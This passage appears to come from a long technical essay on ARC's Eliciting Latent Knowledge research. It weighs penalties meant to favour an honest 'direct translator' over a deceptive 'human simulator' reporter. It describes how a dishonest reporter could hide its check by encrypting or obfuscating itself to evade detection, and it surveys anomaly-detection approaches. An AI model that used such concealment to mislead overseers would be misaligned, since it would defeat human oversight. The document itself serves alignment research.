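The example also defeats a penalty on running time, because ARC assumes that the camera gets coarser as objects grow, so human inference slows down much less than pattern matching does. The spot checks are quick too, since each requires reading only one cell and the nine cells that determined it. If another predictor's rules differ in a way that affects one cell in 20, a hundred random checks find a mismatch 99.4 per cent of the time. Those checks take about 1,000 readings, whereas matching one large pattern takes a million.

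Honest answers can also look absurd in this world. Some patterns emit gliders endlessly, but the humans in the earlier version have no concept of these patterns and see only soup, so they assign almost no probability to a billion gliders coming out of one patch. A translator that correctly forecasts the billion gliders would therefore score lower on plausibility, even with the real predictor.

### People in the starting conditions

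To forecast a video of a real vault, the predictor needs to know the laws of physics and how the atoms are likely to be arranged at the start, including that rooms often contain people. ARC raises this complication against its own counterexample. A distribution over starting conditions that includes people must be very complex, because it contains everything the predictor knows about human psychology. If so, no good predictor is really simple, and the translator might have a lot to describe.

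The Game of Life example avoids the complication because its humans are outside the grid. A predictor can start from a random grid in which each cell is alive with a fixed probability, and this distribution takes almost no bits to describe. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* acknowledges this difference from the real world, but assumes that having people and cameras inside the world makes the problem harder.

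ARC answers that both reporters are equally good at compressing the part of the predictor that describes people, because each fully characterises how a human answers questions. The simulator is still shorter, so the translator has to make up the difference by compressing the rest of the predictor better.

For example, suppose the people in the starting conditions take 100,000 bits, the rest of the predictor takes 5,000, and either reporter saves 1,000 bits on the people.

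| | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | 105,000 | 105,000 |
| Reporter | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Saved on people | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Saved on the rest | At most 5,000 | 0 |
| Total | At least 109,000 | 105,000 |

The simulator leads by at least 4,000 bits, as it did with the 5,000-bit predictor. Adding people has increased both totals by the same amount, which is why Christiano and colleagues describe such attempts as "treading water".

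The weak point in this answer is that starting conditions contain more than people. Rooms also have doors, pedestals and diamonds, and a dictionary that defines a diamond in terms of atoms might shorten the description of a room that has one. In the table, that could save the translator up to 4,000 more bits, which would offset its full length of 10,000 bits. Its total would then be 105,000 bits, only tying with the simulator. The translator's largest possible lead was the simulator's own length, h, and this lead disappears if the simulator's model of a human also saves as many bits as it takes up. The translator could still win if the simulator saved fewer than 1,000 bits, but ARC doesn't estimate how much each reporter would save.

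The starting conditions might not need many bits anyway because, as ARC notes, a predictor could describe something much simpler, from which people later evolve. Christiano's deliberately silly world model did this by running physics from the big bang. ARC doesn't think the complexity of starting conditions makes the penalty work, but says the question "isn't completely settled".

### Penalising reporters that are easy to change

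A checking simulator is a plain simulator with a check in front of it. Deleting the check turns it into a reporter that works with almost any predictor, while an honest dictionary has no such part to delete. Two of the 197 proposals the Alignment Research Center received in its 2022 contest used this difference. They would penalise a reporter that works with many predictors, and also one that a small change would turn into such a reporter.

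ARC's account of the two proposals doesn't include a formula, so the following version is an illustration. The training program looks for the change of at most 500 bits that makes the reporter work with the most predictors, then sets N to the number of predictors the changed reporter works with. The limit has to be well below 1,000 bits, the length of the simulator. Otherwise the program could replace any reporter, including the honest one, with a simulator written from scratch, and every reporter would get the same penalty.

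With a weight of 1 on log₂ N, the repair would not help in the 5,000-bit example, because the plain simulator doesn't use a check and its total stays at 6,000. The repair does allow a heavier weight. ARC had to set the weight to exactly 1 because a higher one rewards simulators for memorising the predictor, and the repair removes that reward.

The next table is for a weight of 10 and a translator that saves 4,000 of the predictor's 5,000 bits, and so has a log₂ N of 1,000. The last row is for a checking simulator disguised so that no change of 500 bits can turn it into one that works with many predictors. The disguise makes it 3,000 bits longer.

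| Reporter | Length | log₂ N | Total at weight 1 | Total at weight 10 | Total at weight 10 with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Human simulator | 1,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 51,000 | 51,000 |
| Checking simulator | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 56,000 |
| Disguised checking simulator | 9,000 | 0 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |

Without the disguised simulator, the repair would succeed, because the translator's total of 20,000 is far below the other two in the last column. But the disguised simulator's total is much lower still.

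ARC rejected the two proposals because of reporters like the one in the last row, which it calls obfuscated. Changing an obfuscated reporter to work with other predictors would be as hard as learning a human simulator from scratch, so the repair doesn't distinguish it from an honest one. ARC writes that the obfuscated version works only with "the real reporter" and is hard to adapt to "other reporters", but it means predictors in both places.

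The same counterexample defeated a larger family of entries. These were based on the assumption that a human simulator must contain a model of a human, and proposed ways to detect that model. For example, a second AI system would try to predict people's behaviour from the reporter's internal activity, or a program would measure how much the reporter had to be altered before it predicted people well. These tests fail to detect an obfuscated simulator, because extracting its model of a human can be harder than learning a new one.

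### How a reporter could hide its check

A dishonest reporter could disguise itself simply by encrypting its model of the human. If the real predictor keeps a fixed map of the building in its latent state, the reporter can compute the decryption key from that map. With any other predictor the key is wrong, so the decrypted model and the answers are gibberish. The reporter has no separate check to delete, and changing a few hundred bits at random would achieve nothing.

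But someone who can run the reporter with the real predictor can defeat this disguise by recording the key. Writing the 128-bit key into the reporter makes it work with almost every predictor, and the change is well under the 500-bit limit. So the disguise's success depends on how well the training program searches for changes. Gradient descent would probably miss the key, but a program built to look for keys would find it.

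ARC's extreme illustration is *indistinguishability obfuscation* (iO), which is meant to withstand attack by any efficient program. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but its workings are hard to understand. It provides iO if no efficient procedure can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that have the same size and always give the same outputs.

This promise only compares two programs, but it has a strong consequence for reporters. Let P be an ordinary checking simulator, and let Q be a program of the same size that gives the same answers but is hard to adapt to other predictors.

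1. Anyone who has Q can obfuscate it. If the obfuscated Q were easy to adapt, Q would be easy to adapt too, so the obfuscated Q must be hard to adapt.
2. Suppose some efficient procedure could adapt the obfuscated P. It would fail on the obfuscated Q, and anyone could see the difference by trying the results on a few other predictors.
3. The procedure would then tell the two obfuscated programs apart, which iO rules out. So the obfuscated P is hard to adapt as well.

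Obfuscation therefore makes P as hard to adapt as the most stubborn program of the same size that gives the same answers, but it doesn't guarantee that a stubborn program exists. ARC makes the stronger claim that iO would make the reporter impossible to adapt to essentially anything, except by running it as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. That is closer to ideal obfuscation, in which the code reveals nothing beyond the program's outputs. Vitalik Buterin's introduction to the subject, *Obfuscation* (2026), explains that, by a 2001 result, no method can do this for every program, because one can run a program on its own code. Researchers turned to iO as the next best goal. The 2001 result leaves open whether a given reporter could be hidden completely.

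### Whether such obfuscation exists

When ARC judged the contest in 2022, it said only that researchers widely considered iO plausible. The evidence for it is now fairly strong. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* gives a construction and proves it secure if four well-studied problems are hard enough. Earlier constructions depended on new conjectures or had no proof. Cryptographers have since reduced the assumptions to three.

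These constructions would not be secure against a large quantum computer, which could break one of their ingredients. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, say the main open question in the area is whether a version that resists quantum computers exists. The candidates for such a version use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. They all depend on non-standard assumptions, many of which other researchers have already broken. Cini, Lai and Woo (2025) propose one of the more recent candidates in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE*. Even the standard lattice problems are under new scrutiny. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports a quantum attack on lattice-based encryption, although the attack would need a computer with more atoms than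 the observable universe contains.

Resistance to quantum attacks matters less for reporters than for banks, because the "attacker" here is the training program meant to adapt the reporter, and it runs on ordinary computers. The existing constructions would be enough to stop it.

The computation required is a bigger obstacle. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) says that iO remains far from practical and proposes a more efficient construction. PSE's *Machina iO*, the roadmap of a project to make iO usable, still lists obfuscation of at least 64 bits as a goal for 2026, with progress at 10 per cent. Obfuscating a neural network that reads a whole latent state is far beyond this.

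Obfuscation makes the simulator longer and slower, but under ARC's rules this isn't enough to make the repair work. The increase depends on the simulator and on the description of the predictor it has memorised, and both can be short. The translator can be arbitrarily long, because in the Game of Life example the breaker can choose objects so large that the translator is longer and slower than the obfuscated simulator, however much obfuscation adds.

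Because of the overhead, nobody will in practice train a reporter that contains real iO by accident. Simpler forms of obfuscation are a more realistic worry, and ARC says they would be enough to defeat each of the entries that tried to detect a model of a human. Programmers have long used such methods to protect their software, and Buterin compares them to the Caesar cipher because people regularly break them. But a training program that makes small changes to a reporter is much worse at undoing obfuscation than a person who is trying to work out how the reporter functions. The repair also means that training rewards a simulator for hiding its check. In the example at a weight of 10, hiding the check lowers the simulator's penalty from 56,000 bits to 9,000, whereas without the repair the simulator gains nothing by hiding it.

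## Does combining the penalty with other methods repair it?

The specificity penalty alone fails when the predictor is simple to describe and the translator is long. ARC therefore sketched ways to combine the penalty, or the idea behind it, with other methods, in much rougher form than the pseudocode. Each combination fails on some counterexample, but not all on the same one.

### Compressing the reporter as well

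The plain penalty uses consistency between the reporter and the predictor so that the reporter helps determine the predictor. Christiano and colleagues suggest also using it so that the predictor helps determine the reporter. Training would set only part of the reporter, and a search would fill in the rest so that the complete reporter's answers fit the predictor. The first part would then be scored on how well the complete reporter answers questions. This adapts Christiano's two-stage scheme from 2021, in which the second stage filled in the simulated humans.

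Their example, which they call unrealistic, is a predictor that represents everything as quarks. A full definition of "diamond" in those terms could be enormous. The first part of the reporter might instead specify only that a diamond is an arrangement of quarks that is rare, occurs in the Earth's mantle, is hard and sparkles. The search then looks for an arrangement with these properties in the predictor's world. A few facts are enough to single out diamonds, so the other things people know about them can be used as predictions to confirm the result. The human simulator can't leave out those other facts, because it has to work out what a person would conclude from a video.

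The plain penalty failed with a predictor of 5,000 bits, a translator of 10,000 and a simulator of 1,000, because the translator's total was at least 10,000 bits and the simulator's was 6,000. Now suppose that 600 bits are enough for the family of arrangements and the facts about diamonds, and that only one reporter in the family fits. The predictor and the translator together then take 5,600 bits, which is less than the simulator's total. If 2³⁰⁰ reporters in the family fit, choosing among them takes another 300 bits, and the translator's total of 5,900 is still lower. The translator has the lower total whenever the family, the facts and the remaining choice together take fewer bits than the simulator, however long the finished dictionary is.

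The search can't create information, though, so the finished reporter contains only what comes from the predictor, from the first part, and from the person or model that judges whether the answers fit. In this example, the 10,000-bit dictionary must either be a long way of writing something shorter or get much of its content from the judge.

The Game of Life example suggests that such dictionaries may often have short descriptions. Storing five large objects took five million bits. But the humans' table gives the rate at which each object emerges from an Active one, and a program can easily find any object that emerges often by running the rules. An outcome with probability q takes log₂(1/q) bits to specify, so object A, which emerges at 5 per cent of steps, takes 4.3 bits, and object E, at 0.1 per cent, takes 10. All five take about 32 bits, plus a few for their orientation and a program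 that runs random grids. This calculation, which ARC doesn't make, shows how a translator can take many bits to store but few to specify. The search would be slow, but it would run once, before anyone asked a question.

The search accepts any reporter in the family whose answers look plausible, and the human simulator's answers always do, so the family has to exclude the simulator and still be short to specify. In the Game of Life this is easy, because the family can be "tests for a fixed pattern of cells in one place", and no such test can simulate a person watching block counts. Other predictors don't allow such a simple family. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a predictor that keeps a list of claims in an internal language, where the position of a fact depends on which other facts the predictor noticed first. Nobody could say in advance which entries an honest reporter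 should read. A rule against reporters that model a human would be hard to enforce, because a reporter could obfuscate its model of the human.

ARC proposes letting training find the family, or a learned regulariser that acts as a softer version of it. Machine learning would then do the job that ARC had been trying to do by hand. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't clear that a suitable family exists, so the possibility of learning one gives little reassurance that the problem has a solution.

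### Why the answers fit

The direct translator and the simulator can both give answers that match human expectations, but for different reasons. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven. A good predictor must have some internal structure that corresponds to this, and the direct translator's answers fit because they expose that structure. The simulator's answers fit because the video shows a steady diamond and the simulator searches for a story that a human would find consistent with the video.

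Suppose the predictor has one neuron for "diamond in the room at ten minutes", another for "diamond in the room at eleven minutes", and a strong connection between them. That connection is a short explanation of why the translator's two answers nearly always agree. Explaining why the simulator's answers agree takes longer, because the explanation has to show how the predictor produces a steady image and then how a simulated human gets from the image to the belief. At the other extreme, the explanation ARC calls "just because" consists of running the whole computation on many inputs and observing that the answers agree.

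Training could then look for a reporter together with a reason for its consistency, and ARC suggests three ways to use the reason:

- It could prefer short reasons, as a better version of a penalty on running time.
- It could prefer reasons that rest on facts about the predictor instead of facts about the reporter.
- It could treat the reason as evidence for the hypothesis that the reporter correctly matches the human's model to the predictor's.

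The last of these works like any other hypothesis test. If one candidate reporter in a million is a correct match, the evidence must exceed 20 bits. A translator whose consistency depends on 30 separate relationships in the predictor, each with a 50% chance of holding by luck, would provide 30 bits. The simulator would provide almost none, because its search for a plausible story would have made the answers consistent anyway.

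This comes close to what the specificity penalty was meant to measure, and it might also catch the simulator that memorises the predictor. That simulator's answers would still be plausible because of its model of a human, and its check plays no part in making them so.

Christiano and colleagues were more excited about this approach than any other, but they couldn't say what a reason is. They considered several definitions, such as a chain of local relationships that together explain a larger one, but didn't settle on any.

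### From reasons to mechanisms

The Alignment Research Center spent much of the next year on that definition. Its late 2022 post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies the idea to the predicted video, without a reporter. The method starts with a set of cases in which nobody tampered with anything, and looks for an explanation of why the predictor's weights produce video of a diamond staying in place. When a new plan also produces such a video, the method checks whether the same explanation applies.

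In a predictor that models physics, the usual explanation for an unchanged picture of the diamond is that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect replica between two frames, the picture still doesn't change, but this explanation no longer accounts for it. A smaller test case uses a Game of Life grid with two sensors. In every training example, the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first because one glider travels between them. The method should flag cases where two unrelated gliders happen to reach the sensors with the same timing.

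Such an explanation is as specific to one predictor as a dictionary is. A predictor that treats objects as basic and permanent would produce the same steady diamond in a different way. But the method doesn't need to count predictors, so it avoids the difficulties of counting them.

The post lists three problems: defining an explanation, using one to spot an abnormal mechanism, and finding explanations. ARC turned to heuristic arguments for the definition. A heuristic argument estimates how a computation behaves from its structure, without proof, and can be revised when someone points out an overlooked consideration. ARC thought there was a good chance that nobody would be able to find the explanations.

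Other researchers have tried to detect anomalies without a theory of explanation. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained detectors on models' internal features to flag cases that differed from the training environment. The detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks, and the researchers judged the technique unready for high-stakes use. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) starts from a trusted set of normal examples and uses influence functions, which can estimate whether a new output depends on the same model parameters as those examples. An output that depends on different parameters would be suspect.

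ARC moved to a narrower target. In *ARC progress update* (2025), it credits most of that year's progress to the goal of beating random sampling at understanding what a neural network will output. Under the matching sampling principle, which ARC hopes is true, an algorithm can estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights at least as well as by running the network on random inputs.

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) achieved this for one kind of network. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* covers multilayer perceptrons, which are simple layered networks. With four hidden layers of 256 units, ARC's best algorithms were more accurate than sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation. They could also estimate the probability of some events about 100 times rarer than sampling could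 reliably detect, with an error below 30 per cent. Rare events matter for the vault, where the successful theft may never turn up in a sample. But the networks had random weights. Training creates structure that the algorithms don't track, and ARC hasn't yet extended them to trained networks.

The original plan is now largely on hold. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a staff member at the Alignment Research Center, describes detecting abnormal mechanisms as an optional part of the agenda that is "mostly on the back burner". He writes that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He can't begin to explain how it would work, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

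According to the same account, ARC hopes to get round obfuscation, which could make a finished network's weights unreadable, by watching training and recording each new structure as it appears. This resembles ARC's earlier suggestion of measuring how much a reporter compresses each training step.

Christiano, who returned in 2026 as ARC's executive director, describes the agenda in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, and he puts the chance of that below 50 per cent. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete, and thinks a failure could become clear within 6 to 12 months. He still believes explanations would help define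 training objectives in terms of the causes of what people observe, but ARC has done little work on this recently because it expects finding explanations to be the bottleneck.

### Counting gates instead of bits

Evan Hubinger and Kate Woolverton tried a more direct repair in March 2022. They first described how a dishonest reporter could get around ARC's version without memorising the predictor. It can store only the predictor's size and give nonsense answers whenever it reads a smaller one. ARC's formula subtracts the size of the smallest predictor that works with the reporter, and no predictor smaller than the real one works with this reporter.

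In the running example, storing the size of a million-bit predictor takes about 20 bits, which gives these totals:

| Reporter | Total if the penalty counts predictors | Total if it uses the smallest predictor that works |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 1,000,500 | 1,000,500 |
| Human simulator | 1,001,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Simulator that checks the size | 1,001,020 | 1,020 |

The check hardly changes the count of working predictors, because nearly all descriptions of up to a million bits are close to a million bits long, and padding makes up any shortfall. The problem comes from using the smallest working predictor as a proxy for the count. Hubinger and Woolverton's own penalty returns to the probability of drawing the real predictor from among those that work. Anyone who prefers searching for the smallest predictor can add random parts to each small candidate before the reporter reads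 it, so that the reporter can't detect its original size.

Hubinger and Woolverton also measured complexity as the number of logic gates in a circuit. A circuit has no loops, so it needs a fresh copy of the laws of physics for every atom at every moment. A predictor that applies a few laws to a vast number of atoms therefore takes few bits to describe but needs a huge number of gates. They thought the simple-predictor counterexample was much less likely in this setting, but gave no argument for this.

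With this measure, a reporter's score is its own gates minus the gates of the smallest predictor that works with it. The translator needs the whole predictor. The simulator can use the predictor's model of a human, so the smallest predictor that suits it contains that model and nothing else. The translator therefore wins if

translator's gates < simulator's gates + gates in the rest of the predictor.

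Without the penalty, the last term would be missing. Memorising the predictor no longer helps the simulator either, because each gate it checks adds at least one gate to the reporter and only one to the smallest predictor that works with it. A clever test that identified the predictor from a few of its gates would be an exception. Hubinger and Woolverton thought such a test unlikely but couldn't rule it out. Even if one existed, the translator would keep an advantage equal to the size of the test.

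So the penalty always helps the translator, but it can't guarantee that training selects it, because the translator may need more gates than the simulator and the rest of the predictor combined. Hubinger reached a similar conclusion about speed penalties in *Musings on the Speed Prior*. He found many extra terms that help the translator more than the simulator, but all of them also needed a preference for simplicity, because a strong enough speed penalty alone selects a lookup table that memorises the training answers. Adding that preference means the simulator can again be selected over the translator, which can be arbitrarily complex.

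### Getting the translation out of a dishonest reporter

A regulariser that fails to favour the translator could still be useful if the reporter it does favour has to translate as an intermediate step. ARC's example is a penalty on the reporter's own computation plus all the predictor's computation behind the values it reads. The translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has worked out that a robber takes the diamond. The simulator has to wait for the end of the video, in case something reveals the theft, such as a rip in the fake screen that the robber left behind.

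A third reporter beats them both. It answers "yes" as soon as it can show either that the diamond will stay in the room or that a human will believe so. This reporter is dishonest when a robber tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond. It answers "yes" because the human will believe the diamond stayed, although nobody can yet tell whether it will. But one of the reporter's two checks is honest translation. If researchers knew that the other check was a shortcut, predicting what the human will believe, they could search for a translator that scores well when paired with it, then keep only the translator.

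In general nobody knows in advance which shortcuts will pay off. ARC's proposal for this is *imitative generalisation*, a method of finding out what a trained network would have learned while keeping the knowledge in a form that people can use. In its basic form, a model learns to predict what humans would say if they changed their beliefs in some way, and a search finds the change that leads to the best predictions, with a penalty for changes that humans consider improbable. Applied to reporters, it would go like this:

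1. Set a person, with AI assistants, the same task as the reporter, including the charges for computation.
2. Search for the notes that give this person the best score. The notes might include a dictionary for the predictor as well as shortcuts.
3. Ask the same person to answer questions as accurately as possible with the same notes and no charges.

An ordinary reporter would keep using its shortcuts after training, but a person who knows that the aim is now accuracy can drop them and use the dictionary.

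Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible, but less than 50 per cent likely, that they could improve the regularisers enough for a typical bad reporter to rely on translation in this way. The search for notes must also be at least as good at finding shortcuts as ordinary training. Notes that a person can use may take more computation to produce than knowledge built directly into a network. Imitative generalisation might not work at all, but if it did, ARC considered combining it with penalties on specificity, complexity and time particularly promising.

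### Many reporters and one alarm

ARC also considered what it would do if it received a powerful AI system and had little time to prepare. It would train many reporters with different regularisers, data, architectures and training algorithms, and treat a plan as dangerous if any one of them reported tampering. It would train one group of these reporters with the penalties on specificity, complexity and time combined.

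The case for heeding a warning from only one reporter depends on how reporters are likely to fail. A reporter that does well in training and badly afterwards is probably simulating a human. If one reporter warns of something that no human would have noticed, it probably got the warning from the predictor. This argument fails if training rewards reporters for alarming answers or for disagreeing with one another.

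When combined with other methods, the specificity penalty only has to select an honest reporter in some of the cases where the other regularisers fail. If it favours the simulator, the other reporters can still reveal the problem.

If each reporter has an independent 10 per cent chance of being honest, the chance that at least one is honest is 65 per cent with ten reporters and 88 per cent with 20. Real failures would be less independent. A predictor with simple laws and an enormous number of parts defeats penalties on complexity, time and specificity together, so adding reporters trained with those penalties would do little against it. More reporters also mean more false alarms. If each one wrongly reports tampering in 1 per cent of safe plans, 20 independent reporters would reject 18 per cent of them.

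Some entrants in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) contest wanted to use the group in the opposite way, by selecting reporters that agree with the rest. ARC replied that this can help only if the group already contains direct translators, and that getting even one would solve most of the problem. If training favours a particular simulator, many reporters will resemble it, so rewarding agreement would favour it further.

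ARC would also use labellers who are likely to make different mistakes, along with a small amount of data labelled with extreme care. It would withhold some data from the predictor, so that the predictor couldn't reliably infer what the human evaluators were able to notice.

ARC thought the combined methods might plausibly work in straightforward cases, where the only difficulty is translating between the predictor's concepts and human ones. It expected them to fail for large models that do their own learning or searching as they run. Such a predictor may build new models of the world inside itself, and a reporter would then have to answer questions honestly using those models as well.

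## When does working with many predictors count in a reporter's favour?

The specificity penalty counts against a reporter that works with many predictors, but there is a serious case for rewarding it instead. Suppose someone builds many predictors with different architectures, training data and random starting points. Their internal quirks will differ, but they all forecast the same world. A reporter that answers well with every one of them can't be relying on the quirks of any one predictor, so it must be reading something they share, and the obvious candidate is information about the world. On this view, a mimic relies on features of one particular model, so it would fail when moved to another.

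There is evidence that different minds arrive at similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have most of the concept before they hear the word. Neural networks also seem to contain many concepts that people recognise. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tendency in models that predict what happens next in an environment. The models were given different pretrained vision networks, and most of them became more alike internally as they trained. Small adapters could join layers from one model to layers from another with limited loss of performance. The exception, a model with an older, convolutional vision network, stayed different.

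### Training one reporter on many predictors

But good predictors also share the video, which is all that the human simulator reads. Its mistakes come from the human it imitates, so moving it to another predictor does not expose them. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) similarly attributes much of the similarity between language models to shared inputs and architecture rather than a common model of reality.

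A reporter's success with many predictors would be good evidence of honesty if the test included misleading videos with correct labels. But that test would detect the simulator even with a single predictor, and people can't supply those labels.

Suppose ARC trained one reporter on several predictors and told it which predictor it was reading. In the running example, the translator takes 10,000 bits, of which about 9,500 describe the particular predictor. Each unrelated predictor needs its own 9,500 bits, so a translator for ten unrelated predictors takes about 95,500 bits. The simulator still takes 1,000 bits, provided that every predictor stores its video in the same format. Rewarding a reporter for working with many predictors therefore favours the simulator.

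A formula shows when this could change. Let t and h be the lengths of the translator and the simulator for one predictor, and let a and b be the bits that each needs for every further predictor. With m predictors their lengths are

translator: t + a × (m − 1)

simulator: h + b × (m − 1).

If the translator starts out longer than the simulator, it can become the shorter of the two only if b is greater than a and m − 1 exceeds (t − h) ÷ (b − a). Making the predictors more alike reduces a, but that isn't enough. Even if one dictionary suited every predictor, the translator would take 10,000 bits and the simulator 1,000. The simulator must also become harder to adapt to other predictors.

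Someone could try to arrange this in the eight-slot example by leaving the six hidden facts where they are and encrypting the two video slots with a different 128-bit key in each predictor. The translator would need nothing new, while the simulator would need another key for each predictor, so the translator would be shorter from the 72nd predictor onwards. But instead of any keys, the simulator could store one program that works out the video from the hidden facts. A real network may also have no separate video slots to encrypt.

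It is unclear how small a could be for real networks. When Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected common similarity measures for network size in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, much of the apparent convergence disappeared, although the same inputs still tended to be close to one another in different networks. A dictionary that depended on which inputs were close might carry over to another predictor more easily than one that depended on exact positions.

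### Facts that every predictor must contain

Wentworth and Lorell give a precise condition under which concepts carry over between models. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, such as footage from two cameras, but may use different internal variables. Once the values of either agent's variables are known, one observation must give no further information about the other. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's variables determine hers, whichever variables he uses.

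She gets the guarantee if and only if her variable can also be worked out from either observation alone. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is an example. Any sizeable portion of the gas reveals it, and once you know it, the details of one portion give almost no further information about the details of a distant one.

The guarantee is of limited use to a reporter. It ensures that a translation exists, but the translation may be long, and each predictor may need a different one. The condition also excludes the facts that matter most in the vault, such as a theft that both cameras miss. It covers only facts that can be worked out from either camera's footage, and those can, in principle, be worked out without the latent state.

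The theorem's approximate version tolerates errors of this kind. Suppose the diamond is gone in one out of every 1,000 cases where both cameras show it. Someone who sees either camera's footage is then uncertain about the diamond by only about 0.011 bits on average. If the other conditions hold exactly, the theorem guarantees that Bob's variables leave at most twice that uncertainty, about 0.023 bits. Bob could meet this bound with variables that record only what one camera shows and miss every hidden theft.

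The condition is more useful when the predictors receive data that the labellers can't interpret. If the signals from two complicated sensors each reveal whether the diamond is there, any predictor that fully explains why they agree must represent that fact. A simulator of a human who understands only the video lacks that information. But the guarantee fails if a thief fools both sensors, which ARC's counterexamples allow.

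### A simulator that borrows the predictor's model of people

The opposite intuition fits one kind of dishonest reporter, the simulator in Christiano's 2021 proposal, which uses the predictor's model of people instead of storing its own. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* describes a similar shortcut. One person puts objects in front of an AI's webcam, and another presses a button on seeing a strawberry. The AI is supposed to learn what a strawberry is, but it could learn "whatever makes the second person press the button", which includes a convincing plastic strawberry. The wrong concept even fits the data better, because it can also account for the person's mistakes, such as slipping and labelling a scarf as a strawberry.

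A reporter that uses the predictor's model of people has to record where that model is, how to query it and where to read the answer. These details differ between predictors, so this simulator is also specific to one predictor, and the penalty does less to distinguish it from the translator. In Christiano's illustration, such a simulator takes 1,000 bits. If all of them also help to describe a million-bit predictor, the simulator's total under the specificity penalty is 1,000,000, against 1,000,500 for the translator in the running example. The translator has the lower total only if fewer than 500 of the simulator's bits also help to describe the predictor.

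Portability can now help the translator. Suppose the borrowing simulator needs 1,000 bits for each predictor, while the translator needs 10,000 for the first and 200 for each additional one. A simulator with its own model of a human takes 50,000 bits and works with every predictor. These lengths are illustrative. The shortest reporter in each row is in bold.

| Number of predictors | Simulator that borrows a model of people | Direct translator | Simulator with its own model |
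|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1,000** | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 10 | **10,000** | 11,800 | 50,000 |
| 20 | 20,000 | **13,800** | 50,000 |
| 100 | 100,000 | **29,800** | 50,000 |
| 300 | 300,000 | 69,800 | **50,000** |

The translator is the shortest reporter when there are between 13 and 200 predictors. Above 200, a simulator that contains its own model of people is the shortest, because its length doesn't grow as predictors are added.

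Working with many predictors counts in a reporter's favour when the likely mimic borrows its model of people from its predictor, when the honest dictionary is easier to adapt to other predictors than the mimic is, and when the dictionary with all its adjustments is still shorter than a complete model of a human. The second condition is hard to meet. An adapter that converts one predictor's whole latent state into another's would let both the dictionary and the mimic work with another predictor, and it would add the same length to each. To meet the condition, the predictors would have to represent objects in similar ways and people in unrelated ways, which seems unlikely if they learned from the same footage.

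ARC treats borrowing as the less important case because of the table's last column. A reporter that can't use the predictor's model of people can still store its own, and doing so can be simpler than honest translation. ARC expects that defeating this self-contained simulator would require exploiting something other than simplicity, and that the two simulators behave alike in most other respects. The self-contained one therefore looks like the harder problem. It is also a more general counterexample, because it applies even to a predictor that knows nothing about people, like the one in the Game of Life.

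That order of priorities suits ARC's aim of handling every conceivable predictor, but someone training a reporter today might reasonably reverse it. ARC says that if the reporter and the predictor are trained together, sharing a model of people "seems almost inevitable", and a real model of a human may be far longer than a dictionary that covers only a few useful questions.

### Training reporters in sequence

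A translator that can't transfer between unrelated predictors might still transfer between similar ones. In its 2022 contest, the Alignment Research Center awarded prizes for this idea to Derek Shiller, to Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, and to Oam Patel. Training would produce a series of gradually stronger predictors, each with its own reporter. The penalty would apply to the difference between each reporter and the one before it, rather than to the length of the whole reporter.

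The hope is that the honest reporter, the translator, is chosen at the start and then kept. For a simple enough predictor, it may be the simplest reporter. Suppose the translator begins at 500 bits and each new predictor adds 50 bits to its dictionary. Switching to a human simulator would take 1,000 bits at any stage, so updating the dictionary is always the smaller change. After 200 steps the translator is 10,500 bits long, more than ten times the length of the simulator, but the next update still takes only 50 bits.

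Training has to settle on each reporter before moving on to the next. If it instead minimised the sum of all the changes, switching to the simulator early would save thousands of bits. ARC connects the proposal with a common hope among machine learning researchers that a system honest early in training will stay honest because small updates are enough to keep it so.

ARC's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a new way of predicting. In the Game of Life, a predictor could track individual cells or whole gliders, and there may be no gradual path between the two methods. The predictor can still change smoothly by averaging the forecasts of both methods and giving the new one very little weight at first, but the translator needs a whole new dictionary for the new method, however little weight it has. If that dictionary takes 5,000 bits, adding a 1,000-bit simulator for the new method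 is a smaller change than adding the dictionary.

The result would probably be a mixed reporter, which translates whatever the predictor still represents in the old way and imitates a human's answers about everything else. As the predictor uses the new method more, the honest part of the reporter covers fewer questions.

The predictor might instead learn to convert between its two methods, for example by tracking distant gliders as objects and turning them into cells when they reach an important region. A reporter could then use that conversion to keep its old dictionary. ARC thinks this is easy to rule out in a worst case, because the predictor may improve its forecasts more by using the same bits for the new method. This is a further assumption about the predictor, and it would be false if the predictor needed the conversion.

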